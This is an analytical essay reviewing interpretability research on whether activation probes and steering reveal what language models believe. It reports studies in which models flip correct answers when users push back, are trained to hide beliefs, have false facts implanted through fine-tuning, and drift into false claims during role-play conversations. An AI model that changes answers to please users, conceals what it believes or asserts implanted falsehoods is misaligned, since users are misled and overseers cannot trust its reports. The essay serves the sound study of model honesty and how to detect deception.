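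In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested whether a truth-related direction affects what a model writes. They used TruthfulQA and models from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters. The attention step in each layer has several heads, each of which adds separately to the hidden state. Li and colleagues trained one probe per head on the last token of supplied answers, and the best probe was 83.3% accurate. They report that probe accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy when it wrote its own answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because guessing gets about half of the true-false labels right but can't be expected to do as well at writing answers.

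They then changed the output of the most accurate heads at every token the model generated:

x′ = x + α σ θ

Here x is a head's output, θ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength of the intervention. The settings chosen for LLaMA-7B were 48 heads and an α of 15. The method raised Alpaca's score for answers that were both true and informative from 32.5% to 65.1%.

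So the model's later computation is sensitive to the direction, but it is hard to conclude more than that. A shift of 15 standard deviations takes the heads far outside their normal range, so the model's response may be weak evidence of how it uses the ordinary, small differences that a probe detects. The direction that classified best also wasn't the one that steered best. In a comparison on LLaMA-7B, the unaltered model scored 30.5%. It scored 31.2% when shifted along a random direction, 34.8% along the probe's own weights and 42.3% along the difference between averages.

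It is also unclear what improved. In an experiment that used only 5% of the questions to find the directions, the share of true answers rose from 31.6% to 49.1%. But accuracy on the multiple-choice version, which compares the probabilities of true and false answers, rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%. If the model had come to regard the true answers as true, we would expect it to rank them higher. More cautious answering would produce much the same pattern, and at high strengths the model did resort to answering "I have no comment". Li and colleagues do not claim to understand the mechanism.

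More generally, successful steering doesn't show a belief because what an agent says depends on its aims as well as its beliefs. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker. If steering a model along some direction makes it say more true things, the steering may have changed what the model treats as true, or only how willing it is to say what it treats as true. The same doubt applies to Dingeto's steering test.

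A better test would look for effects that only a change of belief should have. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model advises someone who is about to go out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation functions as a belief. An answer that merely got worse would be much weaker evidence, because almost any damage to a model makes its answers worse.

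### Consistency across phrasings and subjects

Coherence is a natural requirement for a belief, and it can be tested on statements whose truth nobody knows. But a probe can easily satisfy it by accident, as Farquhar and colleagues proved. For example, a probe that detects "true and commonly believed" can assign perfectly coherent probabilities to a statement and its opposite. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied Contrast-Consistent Search to simple statements and their negations, the probes reached a very low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At the last layer, they gave statements without "not" an average probability of 0.97 and statements with it 0.04. The probes had learned to detect the negation, even though the researchers had subtracted the average difference between the two groups.

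The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Marks and Tegmark found that the directions separating true from false could differ even between statements about cities and the same statements with "not" added. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against a single representation of truth, but they treat uniformity as a practical requirement. A model that represented truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in a sense, but researchers couldn't read them in a new subject without already knowing the answers.

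Incoherence doesn't by itself show that a model has no beliefs, since we credit people with beliefs even though they aren't fully coherent. A more serious problem is that a reading on the same answer can change when nothing relevant to the answer's truth has changed.

### The same answer, one message later

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, had models answer short questions, sent a follow-up message, and measured what changed. Tran separately varied what the user does in the message (asks again, agrees or objects) and whether it contains an answer. Qwen2.5-7B initially got 81 of 200 trivia questions wrong. Asking again corrected none of them. Objecting without offering an alternative corrected 12, but also made 71 correct answers wrong. Just stating the correct answer corrected 57, and stating a wrong one, without objecting, made 77 correct answers wrong.

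Tran also tracked four signals that researchers use to measure confidence: the model's stated confidence, the average probability of the answer's tokens, a probe trained on the first answers and then left unchanged, and P(True). The table shows the average change in each, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Follow-up message | Stated confidence | Token probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
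| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user only repeated the question, the model stated less confidence and repeated its answer with a higher probability, while P(True) did not change. On the 81 answers that were wrong both times, the probe's score rose by 0.38. In 67 of these cases, the second answer was identical to the first. Tran concludes that, on this model, the probe's score tracks whether the model keeps its answer rather than whether the answer is true.

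Part of that rise may be an artifact of how the probe was fitted. It was fitted on the same first answers, so the wrong ones started with very low scores and had far more room to rise than to fall. When Tran refitted the probe on other questions, the rise was still 0.32, but a probe that was losing accuracy would also raise the scores of wrong answers towards the middle of the scale. The finding held on unseen questions for Qwen2.5-7B and, more weakly, for Llama-3-8B, but on four other models it disappeared, reversed or depended on the message. Tran ran no interventions and makes no claim about what any model believes.

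The disagreement among the four signals is more general, and Tran argues correctly that they can't all be estimates of one underlying confidence. Such a confidence could still exist, since each signal may mix it with something else. Token probability, for example, rises when the model repeats words that are already in the conversation. A researcher who calls any one of the signals "the model's belief" should therefore explain why the other three are worse measures of it.

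### When the conversation changes the reading

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* reports that longer conversations can reverse a reading. In its main experiments, the researchers asked Gemma 3 27B yes-no questions, supplied the answer "Yes" in one copy of each question and "No" in the other, and took the reading on that word. When they first gave the model a prompt announcing that it was "opposite day", followed by a few deliberately false answers, a probe trained without this prompt ranked false answers above true ones.

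That probe might have been detecting which answer was expected, so the researchers trained a new one on data that included opposite-day prompts. The new probe had to pick out the true answer whether or not the model was supposed to give it. They then replayed two conversations, one about the model's consciousness and another in which the model praises the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe still worked on general science questions, but it scored false answers higher than true ones on questions about the conversation's topic.

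The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The probe therefore didn't reveal stable knowledge of the truth behind the false answers. A story about a civilisation inside the sun, presented as fiction, hardly affected the readings, so false content in the context isn't enough to change them much.

Interventions were also unreliable. Pushing along one direction made the model answer "yes" more often when there was no earlier conversation. After the conversation about chakras, the same intervention made it answer "no" more often, but after the one about consciousness, it had roughly its original effect. A steering test in one context therefore doesn't establish what a direction does in another.

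A change in the readings need not count against belief, since beliefs are supposed to change with evidence. On the standard Bayesian view, a person who learns E should change the probability of a claim to its old probability given E, and Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require any particular stability over time. But the chakra script gave the model no evidence about chakras. In the scripted argument between two models described earlier, the readings moved back and forth with whichever side was speaking, which is hard to see as learning. The paper interprets the model's representations as fitting the role it is playing.

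The experiments covered only a few conversations, and the official answers to questions like "Do you experience qualia?" are disputable, though the chakra questions are less ambiguous. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a similar reversal, while the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change, so the problem may not go away in larger models.

### Whose verdict?

A model that predicts text has to represent what different speakers think. "Believed by person X" is on Levinstein and Herrmann's list of properties that a probe could detect instead of truth, and the four criteria don't exclude it. If Alice is well informed, a representation of her opinions will be accurate, coherent and uniform, and the model will use it when writing her lines.

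Some evidence suggests that, for elementary facts, models keep some information about truth whoever is speaking. In the experiments of Mallen and colleagues, probes on the middle layers mostly matched the correct answer even when the prompt called for Bob's mistakes. The best probe of von Klinski and colleagues ranked true answers above false ones almost perfectly after prompts that set up a character with false beliefs. Both results concern simple questions. Readings of general facts also stayed correct through the conversation about chakras.

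This still doesn't settle whether the verdict is the model's own. The helpful assistant is also a character produced by training, and a probe fitted on its turns might be reading that character's opinions. One could answer that the model has no other self to hold the verdict, and that people want to know the assistant's stable opinions anyway. But then one can say what the model believes only in a given role, and a researcher has to specify that role along with the reading.

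### Facts that researchers implant

Researchers can test the link between readings and belief more directly if they control what a model has learned. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They did this with a persuasive system prompt, by editing specific weights, or by training the model further on about 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with ordinary web text. They judged how deeply the model believed a fact by whether it applied the fact in related tasks, held on to it when challenged, and represented it the way it represents genuine knowledge.

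For the last of these, they trained a probe on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge, then gave the model both the false and the real answers to questions about the implanted fact. The probe mostly classified the false answer as true and the real one as false, whether the fact was implanted by prompting or by training on documents. The exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

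By that reading, the two methods worked about equally well. But when the researchers told the models to answer from first principles, or had a second model argue against the false fact, the prompted models often abandoned it, while the document-trained ones usually defended it. So the same kind of reading can occur whether the model drops a claim at the first objection or argues for it over several turns.

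Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter probe on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts and trained probes to find a direction that separated all the false ones from true statements, including on topics left out of training. The probes detected most of the false facts, except for the most plausible ones implanted by document training. Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding that the model secretly disbelieved the detected facts. The invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have picked up a trace of that style.

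Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a similar mismatch with a different kind of reading. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. They stated each fact in a special tag beforehand so that the model would learn to treat anything in the tag as true. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new false facts without mentioning the tag in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training.

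The researchers translated the model's middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". When the tag contained a false fact, these terms appeared often in the original model's translation but rarely in the trained model's, about as rarely as for a true fact. Yet the trained model abandoned the tagged facts under pressure more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact. The original model wouldn't write as if the false fact were true, so the researchers gave it the trained model's words, and its reading came partly from that supplied text. A check on the prompt alone gave similar results.

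### The case for judging by behaviour

These experiments use behaviour to judge what a model believes, and treat the reading as one more piece of evidence. Sutradhar and Roger explicitly define "believes" as "behaves as if". This fits a long tradition in philosophy. On a dispositional account, believing that it will rain means being ready to take an umbrella, cancel the picnic and say "yes" when asked. Decision theorists derive a person's beliefs from their choices, and Davidson derived them from what people say and do. Neither approach needs an inner representation, and people successfully attributed beliefs to one another for thousands of years without looking inside a brain.

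On a dispositional account of belief, the text a model generates across many situations counts for more than a decoded feature. A correct answer that a model never gives, endorses or acts on is at most information it contains. Many cases of hidden knowledge are less extreme. For example, Gemma-2-9B never wrote "Volvo Buses", but it readily agreed that the answer was right when asked. A dispositional account can count this readiness to agree, which can be observed without a probe, as part of a belief.

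Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a belief needs no inner representation in general, but they argue that models are a special case because their behaviour is such thin evidence. With people, one can offer a reward for honest probabilities. Suppose someone reports a probability x and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. If the person's real probability is p, the expected payment is

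1 − p + 2px − x²

which is highest when x = p. Someone who is 70% sure expects 79 cents for reporting 0.7 and only 70 cents for reporting certainty. A language model can't receive the money, and there is no reason to think it would want it. Researchers do have complete access to its activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking there.

Their argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. The systems they described did little more than assign probabilities to the next word. A year later, Slocum and colleagues could test whether a model would write the false baking temperature into code for a smart oven, and whether it would allow for that temperature when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. These tasks are much closer to the choices people use to infer each other's beliefs.

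Behaviour is also imperfect evidence of belief, because training can shape it directly. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for using the tagged fact without citing the tag. Its belief rate went up, but they warn that this training makes the measure harder to trust, because the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the source. Even a model that acted as if it believed something in every situation tested might act differently in a new one.

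Readings of activations haven't filled this gap. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) built 13 models trained to hide a belief, and checked that the belief appeared in their written reasoning and carried over to tasks they hadn't trained on. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. On the 13 trained models, the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse, while a judge that read the written reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This result favours generated text as evidence, but less than it seems to, because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

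The disagreement between the two approaches is smaller than it looks. Herrmann and Levinstein require a representation to guide the model's output, so they also need behaviour to confirm a reading. Someone who prefers behavioural evidence has reason to value a reading that predicts behaviour. If a probe scores "Volvo" above "BMW" for the B58, researchers can ask the model which company's dealer would stock parts for one, or have it fill in a form for a bus depot. A reading that predicted these responses when the model's direct answer didn't would be good evidence for a belief, even on a dispositional account. Gekhman and colleagues didn't run such tests.

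### Recognising a name

People who defend saying that models have hidden beliefs often think of someone who can't remember an old teacher's name but recognizes it immediately on hearing it. It seems right that this person knew the name all along, and a model looks similar when it can't produce an answer but its internal state gives a high reading for that answer. Calderon and colleagues showed that models do pick out many answers that they fail to recall.

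The comparison works best when the model itself picks the answer or agrees with it, and fails when only a probe identifies the answer. The person who hears the teacher's name endorses it and can use it, for example to look up an address. In the Volvo case, the model's own verdict favoured "BMW" over "Volvo", and only the probe ranked them correctly. A closer human parallel would be someone who hears the name and sincerely says they don't recognise it, but whose brain scan shows a response that a computer has learned to associate with familiar names. Most people would say that some trace of the name remained, but would hesitate to say that the person believed it was the teacher's.
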